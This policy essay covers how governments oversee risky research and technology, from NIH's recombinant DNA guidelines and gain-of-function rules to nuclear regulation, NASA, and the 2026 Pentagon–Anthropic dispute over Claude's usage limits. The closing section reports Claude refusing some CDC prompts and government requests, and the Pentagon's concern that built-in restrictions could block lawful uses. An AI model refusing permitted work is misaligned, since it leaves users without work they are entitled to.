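Most American companies followed the guidelines though no law required them to. In January 1980 NIH added a section to the guidelines that let companies register experiments and have NIH check the membership of their biosafety committees, the local panels that review risky work. By 1983, 51 companies had registered a committee. NIH also reviewed requests to grow more than ten litres of modified bacteria, which companies had to do to produce human insulin and growth hormone. To protect trade secrets, officials looked at a company's papers in advance and handed back any that they might have to release to the public.

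Companies had practical reasons to cooperate. They expected some regulation and preferred to help write it. The National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology* reports that Richard Mahoney of Monsanto argued that firms that fought the government would end up with rules that made their jobs harder. Any company hoping to sell a drug also had to deal with the FDA. When NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, the health secretary, Joseph Califano, moved to have the FDA and other regulators use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to private research.

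Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic gene-cloning technique, and one of the inventors said the university intended to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Compliance also became easier as NIH relaxed the rules. By 1981, scientists could do about 85% of the permitted experiments at the lowest containment levels.

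Researchers did not always follow the guidelines even where they were binding. In early 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, working on the insulin gene, used a plasmid (a loop of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before NIH had certified it. He thought it had already been approved, but the laboratory kept working with the resulting clones after discovering the mistake and destroyed them only later. Yi describes the episode as part of a commercially driven race to clone insulin.

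Nobody knows how many companies broke the guidelines, because NIH had no power to inspect them and no accident exposed a violation. Alexander Rich of MIT estimated that scientists had done between 100,000 and a million recombinant DNA experiments in about ten years without so much as "a sniffle". The voluntary system therefore never faced a case where following the rules cost a company a lot and breaking them hurt people. By the mid-1980s several companies had begun to bypass the NIH committee and take proposals directly to the agencies with legal authority over their products.

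### The same gap in 2026

The United States has no general laboratory biosafety law with enforceable penalties, and most federal policy does not cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The current dispute is about gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat.

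Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, gave officials 180 days from May 5, 2025, to develop a strategy for governing dangerous research of this kind done without federal money. They also had to propose legislation to grant any powers they lacked.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* followed on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that stopping all such research by American organisations requires further legislation, and leaves the options to a working group. The deadline for proposing a law had passed more than eight months earlier.

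Suppose three teams want to run the same experiment, which would make an influenza virus spread more easily between mammals and could cause a serious outbreak. The strain is not on the government's list of specially controlled pathogens.

A university team that wants a federal grant to make a virus more transmissible must assess its own proposal against the policy's definition of dangerous research and state the result in writing. A designated university official then certifies the application. If the experiment might meet the definition, a university committee weighs its risks and benefits, and a national review body advises the funding agency. Because making this virus more transmissible could have grave consequences, the agency must refuse to fund the work. If a team doing approved work unexpectedly produces such a virus, it must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours. For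 a false statement, the university can lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

A private foundation funds a second team at the same university, so the funding ban does not apply to that team's experiment. The university must still identify the project and report it to its main federal funder in life sciences, but only once a year, so the team could finish before anyone in government hears of it. The university's biosafety committee would probably have to approve the genetic work first, because NIH's existing guidelines cover such research at institutions it supports "regardless of source of funding", according to its *Notice of National Biosafety Stewardship Month and Health and Safety Requirements*. The government "strongly" encourages the university to have procedures for stopping the experiment, but does not require them. A university with hundreds of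 millions of dollars in grants might well stop it anyway to avoid trouble with its main funder.

A company with no grants can run the experiment without reporting it under the policy, though state law, local law and general workplace safety rules may still apply. The government strongly encourages the company to set up similar oversight and warns that failing to do so could affect its chances of getting federal money later. A company that expects never to want that money has a V of zero in the bargaining formula for funding conditions. If the university turned the foundation's project away, the scientists could try to take it to the company.

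This boundary has caused disputes. In 2022 Boston University researchers made a hybrid of two strains of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH said the university should have consulted it first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIH money had only helped develop the tools. The city's health commission, whose approval did not depend on who was paying, had already reviewed the work.

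Later that year, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly vacant warehouse. The warehouse held an unlicensed private laboratory with about 1,000 mice and containers labelled with the names of pathogens. Federal prosecutors charged its operator over misbranded medical test kits under the law on selling medical devices, which applied to him whether or not he had a grant.

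NIH is now trying to widen its own rules. In August 2026 it published a draft policy that would replace its recombinant DNA guidelines and cover most kinds of biological hazard. The policy would apply to every relevant project at any institution that receives NIH money, and those institutions would have to post all their accident reports online (NIH, 2026). For everyone else, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invites ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance", similar to its approach to companies in 1980. ABSA (2026), an association of biosafety professionals, had asked for a way of assessing risk that works regardless of who pays.

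The Common Rule, the federal regulations on ethics review and informed consent in research on people, likewise binds mainly research that federal agencies conduct or fund. In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether this affected their emotions. The journal that published the results in 2014 expressed concern about consent, but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. The government proposed in 2015 to extend the rule to all clinical trials at institutions that receive federal money for research on people, but dropped the idea from the final version. A Maryland law has applied the rule to all research on people in the state since 2002.

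### Rules that bind everyone

The US select agent programme controls several dozen pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and plague. All American institutions and individuals that possess, use or transfer one must follow its rules, according to NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. They have to register, undergo security checks, keep records and admit inspectors. Possessing a listed agent without registering can lead to five years in prison. In 2007 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention suspended all select agent work at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report an infected worker, and the university later paid a $1 million fine.

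The programme works from a list partly because a scientist who could go to prison needs to know exactly which samples the law covers. But a list can miss a new danger, such as the altered influenza virus in the example. The July 2026 policy asks scientists to judge whether an experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". This covers more, but even some supporters of tighter rules worry that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A funding agency can resolve doubtful cases by answering applicants' questions, but courts might strike down a criminal law this vague.

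British law on embryo research avoids the problem by covering all such research, whoever pays for it. Since 1991, anyone doing research on human embryos in Britain has needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. Nobody may keep an embryo for research beyond 14 days of development, and unlicensed research can lead to prison. In 2016 the authority, which did not fund the work, allowed Kathy Niakan's team at the Francis Crick Institute in London to edit genes in embryos, on the condition that the embryos not be used to start a pregnancy.

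### What a government gives up by refusing to pay

The United States took almost the opposite course. In 1994 an expert panel recommended that NIH fund some embryo research if each project was reviewed and, in most cases, embryos were grown for no more than 14 days. But since 1996 Congress has barred the health department from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. The panel's conditions therefore never bound anyone, and the research continued without federal money. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells with funding from the company Geron, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded work.

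NIH regained some influence by paying for a later stage of the research. Under guidelines it adopted in 2009, it funds work on embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos that were donated voluntarily, with written consent and without payment. Anyone who wants federally funded scientists to use their cells therefore has a reason to meet these standards, even though NIH did not pay to create the cells.

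American start-ups have been raising private money since 2025 to edit human embryos. Preventive announced about $30 million in funding in October 2025 and said it would study whether editing could safely prevent inherited disease. Manhattan Genomics, founded the same year, has similar aims. NIH cannot fund their experiments on embryos, so it has no grants for that work to withdraw and no research plans to review. A company in Britain would need a licence before its first experiment.

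The main federal barrier these companies face is that they would need the FDA's permission to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Congress has stopped the agency from considering such applications since late 2015. The companies can still edit embryos in the laboratory in most states, or look for a country that would allow a pregnancy.

Many supporters of the ban on funding embryo research think it wrong to make taxpayers pay for destroying embryos, and they may accept that the government loses influence over privately funded work. That loss matters more for the 2026 ban on gain-of-function funding, because the case for that ban rests more on safety. If a private laboratory takes up work that NIH has refused to support, the danger remains and the government knows less about it. The 2026 policy reduces this risk at universities by requiring them to report private projects as a condition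 of their other grants.

### The case for funding conditions

Speed is the best argument for setting safety rules through grants. NIH issued its guidelines 16 months after Asilomar, whereas OSHA's safety standards took nearly eight years on average. Britain's embryo law came six years after the official inquiry that recommended it. In May 2025, NIH stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the executive order.

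Funders can also correct their mistakes quickly. *Pathogen Security*, a 2015 article, praises the recombinant DNA guidelines because scientists could update them as their view of the risks changed. From the end of 1978, NIH revised them about every three months. If the rules had been written into law in 1977, every laboratory might have been left with precautions that experts soon considered unnecessary. But the original guidelines had no process for revision, and Fredrickson wrote that they stayed practically frozen for two and a half years while officials dealt with hearings, lawsuits and critics who wanted more say.

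The guidelines also influenced many people they did not bind. Other countries adopted modified versions, and biosafety committees became normal at biotechnology companies. Many of the industry's first scientists came from universities that already followed the rules. Herbert Boyer, for example, was a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, when he co-founded Genentech in 1976. The norms could spread this way because NIH supported most of the affected research when it wrote the guidelines. A public funder that wrote similar rules for AI today would reach far fewer of the leading researchers.

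## Are state-run projects safer than private ones?

A government that owns a dangerous project can give orders to the project's managers without attaching conditions to a grant or waiting for a statute. This would make the project safer if the government wanted safety more than results and the managers had good reason to look for hazards.

### What ownership changes

If a government could write every safety measure it wanted into a contract and enforce them all, a company would do the job as safely as public employees. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies what happens when the contract is incomplete. When a situation arises that the contract does not cover, the owner of the facility decides what to do. A private contractor can then change procedures without the government's approval, which a public manager would need.

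Suppose a contractor runs a hazardous laboratory and could save $10 million by employing fewer safety staff at night, but this would increase the expected harm to the public by $14 million. The contract does not mention night staffing, so the contractor makes the cut, keeps the savings and bears none of the harm. If the government owned the laboratory, the manager would need its approval, and a government that cared about the public would refuse.

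Now suppose the person in charge could invent a better alarm system. Inventing it would take effort worth $4 million, and the public would gain $12 million. The contractor could sell the invention to the government. If they split the gain equally, the contractor would receive $6 million, which is enough to justify the effort. A public manager has less bargaining power, because the government could replace the manager and still use part of the idea. If half the gain depends on keeping the manager, the two sides bargain over only $6 million. The manager would get $3 million, which is less than the effort is worth, and so wouldn't invent the system.

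| Net effect on society | Private contractor | Public manager |
|---|---|---|
| **Cut in night staff** | Goes ahead: −$4 million | Government refuses: 0 |
| **Better alarm system** | Goes ahead: +$8 million | Nobody invents it: 0 |
| **Total** | +$4 million | 0 |

Private operation is better in this example, but public ownership would be better if the cut did more than $18 million of harm. The owner's veto is therefore most valuable when a bad decision could cause a disaster.

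In the general model, the person in charge puts effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. The cuts save *c(e)* but reduce quality by *b(e)*, and the improvements add *β(i)*. Society benefits most when *e* and *i* maximise *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*. A contractor instead maximises *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*, which leaves out the loss of quality and counts only half the value of improvements. A public manager maximises *(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*, where *λ* is the share of the gains that depends on keeping that manager. This includes the loss of quality, but the manager receives so little of any gain that both kinds of effort are too low. Hart and colleagues conclude that private operation always costs less, but its quality may be better or worse.

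Their main analysis assumes that a cut saves at least as much money as the lost quality is worth, although they say it is easy to add cases like the night staff, where the loss exceeds the saving. If the government learned of such a cut in time, it could pay the contractor between $10 million and $14 million to drop it, and both sides would gain. But the contractor would then have a reason to think up harmful cuts to get paid for dropping them.

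The model's main application is to prisons. A Tennessee evaluation covering 15 months recorded 214 injuries to prisoners and staff at a private prison, compared with 21 and 51 at two state prisons. The evaluators nonetheless rated all three highly and thought the prisons might have reported injuries differently. Hart and colleagues favour private companies for building weapons, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform and inventiveness matters a great deal. They think the state should keep control of nuclear stockpiles and the armed forces. The state can dismiss a general it suspects of treason, but it might have to wait until a private company clearly breaks its contract, which could be too late.

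Hart and colleagues note that regulation can also be treated as an incomplete contract, so a regulated company may exploit gaps in the rules as a contractor does. But a company that the government regulates but doesn't pay has no guaranteed buyer for a safety improvement. Unless its customers will pay more for a safer product, it may share the contractor's incentive to make harmful cuts but not the incentive to invent better alarms.

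The model's case for public ownership depends on the government using its veto to protect the public. Hart and colleagues consider politicians who take bribes, reward supporters with jobs or fail to enforce contracts, but not a government that wants a facility's output so badly that it would approve dangerous cost cuts.

### Public and private facilities under the same laws

Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, compared how well public and private facilities obeyed two American environmental laws. They examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They adjusted for factors such as facility size, past violations, local poverty and the state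 where the facility was located.

Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than similar private ones to break air pollution rules, and about 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations. Public water utilities had about 14% more violations of health standards than private ones, and 29% more failures to test water or report the results properly. The testing and reporting figure is probably the most informative about management, because even a well-run utility can break a health standard if it draws its water from a dirty river.

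The absolute differences are small. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke the air rules in a typical year, and public ownership raised the chance by about one percentage point. The average water utility had 0.15 health violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.02.

Regulators were also about 20% less likely to fine public power plants and hospitals that had broken air pollution rules than private ones that had done so. They were 1% less likely to punish these public facilities at all and 3% less likely to take formal action against public water utilities, but both differences could be due to chance.

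Konisky and Teodoro attribute the results to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while a public manager may have to persuade elected officials to raise taxes or water bills. Public agencies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost a Supreme Court case in 1978 over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, but Congress exempted the dam from the law the following year.

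Regulators' usual threats are also weaker against the state. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, point out that a fine on a public agency falls on the public the regulator is trying to protect. The Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy for polluting. A public manager therefore faces higher costs of complying and lower expected penalties than a private one. The political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal warned in 1977 that large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation "may be incompatible".

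This is the best direct comparison of public and private ownership here, but the facilities it covers are very different from a national project to build a dangerous technology. Most of the public water utilities belonged to local governments, and many of the private hospitals were probably charities rather than profit-seeking firms. Ownership was not randomly assigned, so public facilities may have had older equipment or poorer customers in ways that the adjustments missed. When the researchers included every type of large air polluter, the difference in compliance was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of water systems by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference, though Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

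The violations were also mostly routine, and a facility can keep its paperwork in order and still have a disaster. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky cautioned against treating the results as a simple argument for privatisation, which can reduce accountability. Governments could instead give public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

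### What happened when reactors changed hands

A common argument for state ownership is that companies under pressure to make money will neglect safety. The sale of American nuclear reactors offers a partial test. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Regulators had set the utilities' prices largely to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices, so they kept more of the profit from running a reactor well and lost more when it shut down. Because most of the sellers were also private companies, the sales tested the effect of stronger profit incentives rather than of private ownership.

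In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes at reactors that utilities had sold with changes over the same period at reactors they had kept, so that industry-wide improvements would not be mistaken for effects of the sales. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors also produced more electricity. She reports declines in fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' radiation exposure and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), but the estimates were imprecise because these events are rare. An earlier version, Hausman (2011), claimed only that safety had not deteriorated and, in some cases, had improved.

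Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the initiating events after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods, and found much smaller and less significant effects. The remaining effect was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

It is unsurprising that two years of data could affect the result this much. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in fiscal 2007, among 104 reactors. When shutdowns are this rare, a few bad months at the unsold plants could make the sold ones look safer. Together, the two studies give little reason to think that the sales made reactors more dangerous, and only weak evidence that they made them safer.

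Hausman attributes her result to the money an owner can lose if an accident closes a reactor for months while electricity is profitable. She adds that this incentive depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut down unsafe plants. The incentive would also be weaker at a reactor that was about to close, because its owner would have few future profits to protect. A company's liability for a catastrophe is limited, so even a profitable owner has too little reason to prevent one. None of the measures directly captures the risk of a catastrophe, which matters most.

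Some evidence suggests that scrutiny itself improves safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors reported fewer safety events if their operating licences had taken longer to review, after adjusting for many other factors. Reviewers may have found and fixed more problems during the longer reviews. But the longer reviews were not assigned at random, so the reactors may have differed in ways the study did not adjust for.

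### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The NRC exists because an earlier arrangement failed. After the Second World War, Congress gave the new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) control of the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories, and a near-monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law opened the field to private companies, and the AEC then had to build weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do all three jobs well, and that the AEC put its military and promotional work first. Both were historians at the NRC, which replaced the AEC as regulator, but critics at the time made much the same complaint.

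The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered to do research for companies that built reactors, help fund some of the research they did themselves, and lend them nuclear fuel without a usage charge for seven years. It therefore had a stake in the success of the industry it regulated. In 1955 one of its commissioners, Willard Libby, feared that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

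The conflict soon affected a decision about a reactor. In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental fast breeder reactor beside Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts had reservations about the design, but the agency granted a construction permit. In October 1966, a loose metal plate blocked coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The accident does not fully vindicate the panel, because the plate was a late addition intended to make the reactor safer. But granting the permit shows how an agency with authority over safety can set aside advice when it also wants a project to go ahead.

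By the 1960s, critics were complaining that the Atomic Energy Commission's rules on radiation, reactor design and plant location were too weak, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In response to such criticism, the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) proposed separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. President Ford signed the resulting law in October 1974, and the NRC and a separate energy research agency opened in January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

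The split did not prevent the worst accident at an American commercial reactor. About half the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, four years after the NRC opened. The agency then put much more emphasis on training operators and on small equipment failures that could lead to a severe accident. A regulator that doesn't have to promote an industry has less reason to ignore its dangers, though it can still misjudge them.

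Private companies owned most of the power reactors that the AEC licensed, so the agency's conflict of interest didn't come from owning them. A government that regulates a private technology while relying on it for prestige or military strength can have the same conflict.

### The nuclear weapons complex

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned the factories that made US nuclear weapons. Private contractors ran them, much as they had during the Manhattan Project, but the AEC and later the Energy Department decided what the factories produced and largely policed safety there themselves. Because of secrecy, most outsiders could not check how safe the factories were.

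In December 1949, Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air in an experiment to help detect Soviet plutonium production. People living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. Hanford also stored liquid waste in 177 underground tanks, dozens of which have leaked or probably leaked. In 1983 the Energy Department disclosed that its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge had lost or could not account for roughly two million pounds of mercury. Cleaning up the whole nuclear weapons complex will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

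The Atomic Energy Commission's treatment of uranium miners shows that even a buyer with great power over its suppliers does not make them safer unless it uses that power. From 1947 to 1966 the commission was the only legal buyer of American uranium ore, so it could have refused to buy from mines without proper ventilation. But it said that safety in private mines was not its responsibility. Many miners developed lung cancer after breathing radioactive gas, and in 1990 Congress set up a fund to compensate them and their families.

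Outsiders slowly gained power over the nuclear weapons plants. The Energy Department argued that its control of nuclear work exempted the Y-12 weapons plant from the national hazardous waste law, until a federal court ruled against it in 1984. In June 1989, FBI agents and environmental officials raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. Rockwell, the contractor, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine.

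Ohio tried to fine the Energy Department over pollution at its Fernald uranium plant, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that federal law did not allow such fines for past violations. Congress changed the hazardous waste law later that year so that states could fine federal facilities. Until then, Ohio could have fined a private company for past violations but could not fine the federal government for the same ones.

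This poor record doesn't prove that private ownership would have been safer. Many private chemical companies also dumped waste carelessly in those decades, and a private bomb factory working under the same Cold War deadlines might have done as badly. Naval Reactors, which is also state-run and exempt from outside regulators, has a far better safety record.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA owned the space shuttle, but contractors built it and did much of the work. On January 28, 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather because cold could stop the rubber seals in the joints from working. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's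 management withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' original advice.

This reverses the roles in the night staff example, since the contractor's engineers wanted a costly precaution and the public owner's managers argued against it. NASA had promised frequent flights and was under pressure to keep to its schedule. Its safety staff could not easily resist, because some worked under the managers whose decisions they were supposed to check. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

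After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters that reported directly to the head of the agency. But on February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, again killing seven people. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had tried to get images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigators blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam. They found that safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their money, so the office was less independent than it appeared on the organisation chart.

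Funding dependence can therefore weaken safety oversight even within a single agency. The Columbia investigators recommended that an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. Its engineers would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The investigators cited Naval Reactors as an organisation that kept its technical standards separate from schedule and cost pressures.

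### Why independence matters more than ownership

Accident inquiries are weak evidence for a general rule, because investigators rarely spend years studying a project that went well. Many safe projects may have had similar deadlines and safety staff with as little independence. Still, at the AEC, the weapons plants and the shuttle programme, the people responsible for producing results could overrule, ignore or underfund the people responsible for safety, and ownership doesn't explain that shared weakness.

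The example of Naval Reactors, whose director is protected by law from such pressure, suggests that a state project can avoid this problem without an outside regulator. But this arrangement relies heavily on the director's judgment, and outsiders would struggle to intervene if a future director were careless. An outside regulator that can inspect and stop the work offers some protection against that.

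State ownership makes it harder to create an independent regulator that can stop a project. In 1988, after problems at US nuclear weapons plants became public, Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to examine the plants. The board can investigate and make recommendations, to which the energy secretary must respond publicly, but it cannot order a plant to close, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a private power company to shut down its reactor. In wartime or an arms race, a government would be especially reluctant to let an independent body stop its own project, and it could cite national security to keep outsiders away.

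A government that took over a private project, including one developing AI, would gain the owner's power to veto dangerous decisions. But the takeover might weaken the regulator that could have stopped the private company, unless the government gave that regulator clear legal power over state managers before the work began.

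## How much control over AI labs does the government have as a customer?

The US government buys from several frontier AI labs but owns none of them. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Spread evenly, that is at most about $25 million a quarter, or roughly 0.15% of the $17 billion Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026.

The Pentagon's share of Anthropic's revenue was larger when it signed the agreement. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $25 million would have been about 1.8% of it. That share then fell to a twelfth of what it had been as sales to other customers grew, though the agreement did not change. OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement has the same ceiling, which would be about 0.25% of OpenAI's latest quarterly revenue.

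In the bargaining formula for funding conditions, V is therefore tiny compared with the rest of the business. A condition that cost Anthropic 0.2% of its sales would outweigh the whole agreement, even if the staff who worked on the agreement had nothing else to do. Agencies and defence contractors also get Anthropic's models through other companies, so the agreement is only part of the government's custom. But it gives the government little direct leverage, and in early 2026 the Pentagon turned to a stronger form of pressure.

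### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. The Pentagon's version of Claude had looser rules than the commercial one, and officials could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

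In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy on January 9, 2026, with an AI strategy that gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services (Tillipman, 2026, *Military AI Policy by Contract*). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

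On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", though Anthropic had to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower and excluded Anthropic from work on national security systems. On March 4 the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

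### The argument about a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". On this view, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and the president and his appointees decide what it will do within those limits. Voters can't remove Anthropic's leaders as they can a president. If every supplier could add its own exceptions, a software company that disapproved of a lawful military plan might be able to block it.

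The Pentagon also worried about how it would get exceptions in practice. Michael said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time if they needed one. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a military customer faces operational uncertainty when a vendor it relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

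Changing the contract would not have removed all of the risk, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some requests. The Pentagon told the California court that Anthropic could secretly build its moral judgments into a future model, whatever the contract permitted. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

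Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

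Under the existing arrangement, Anthropic could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it, so "veto" poorly describes the control the company had. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have found out. The worry about training is harder to answer, since even the developer cannot fully predict a model's behaviour, but it applies to every lab's models, including those the Pentagon went on buying.

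### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of either statute.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No one at the Pentagon had called the two restrictions a security risk in the two years they had been in place. Lin also held that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

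Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI suppliers. But she treated the sweeping ban as an exercise of sovereign rather than contractual power, so the government could not claim the extra latitude it gets when managing its own contracts. The courts that ruled on the vaccination clause for federal contractors had debated a similar distinction between the government's authority as a buyer and its authority as a regulator.

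The federal appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon. In April it declined to suspend the exclusion, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one.

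Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, which the First Amendment does not protect, and not for its views on regulating AI. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which left officials unsure whether the model would perform when needed. (Lin read the same episode differently. An Anthropic executive had made a comment to another vendor, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.)

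The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" or disrupt its use. Katsas held that this does not require bad intent. The test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a security risk once it is willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

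The two courts disagree about why the government acted, and the free-speech question depends on that. Their rulings do not conflict on every point, because the statute before Lin is worded more narrowly and refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system.

The September ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that sided with the executive. The case was still open in November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling too.

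### What OpenAI agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon, with protections against the same two uses. The company accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule. OpenAI has published only extracts of the agreement, so the comparison is incomplete.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement, as far as it is public |
|---|---|---|
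| **Permitted uses** | All lawful uses except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | "All lawful purposes", with references to existing law and Pentagon policy on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| **Who interprets the limits** | The contract would state them, whatever the government thought lawful | The government, at least at first, because the limits refer to laws and policies that it applies |
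| **Who runs the technical safeguards** | Anthropic trains the model but cannot monitor or control it once installed | OpenAI, which says it runs the model in its own cloud with "full discretion" over its safety systems |
| **If the law changes** | The two exceptions would stay | OpenAI says today's standards would still apply, but the published text does not settle this |
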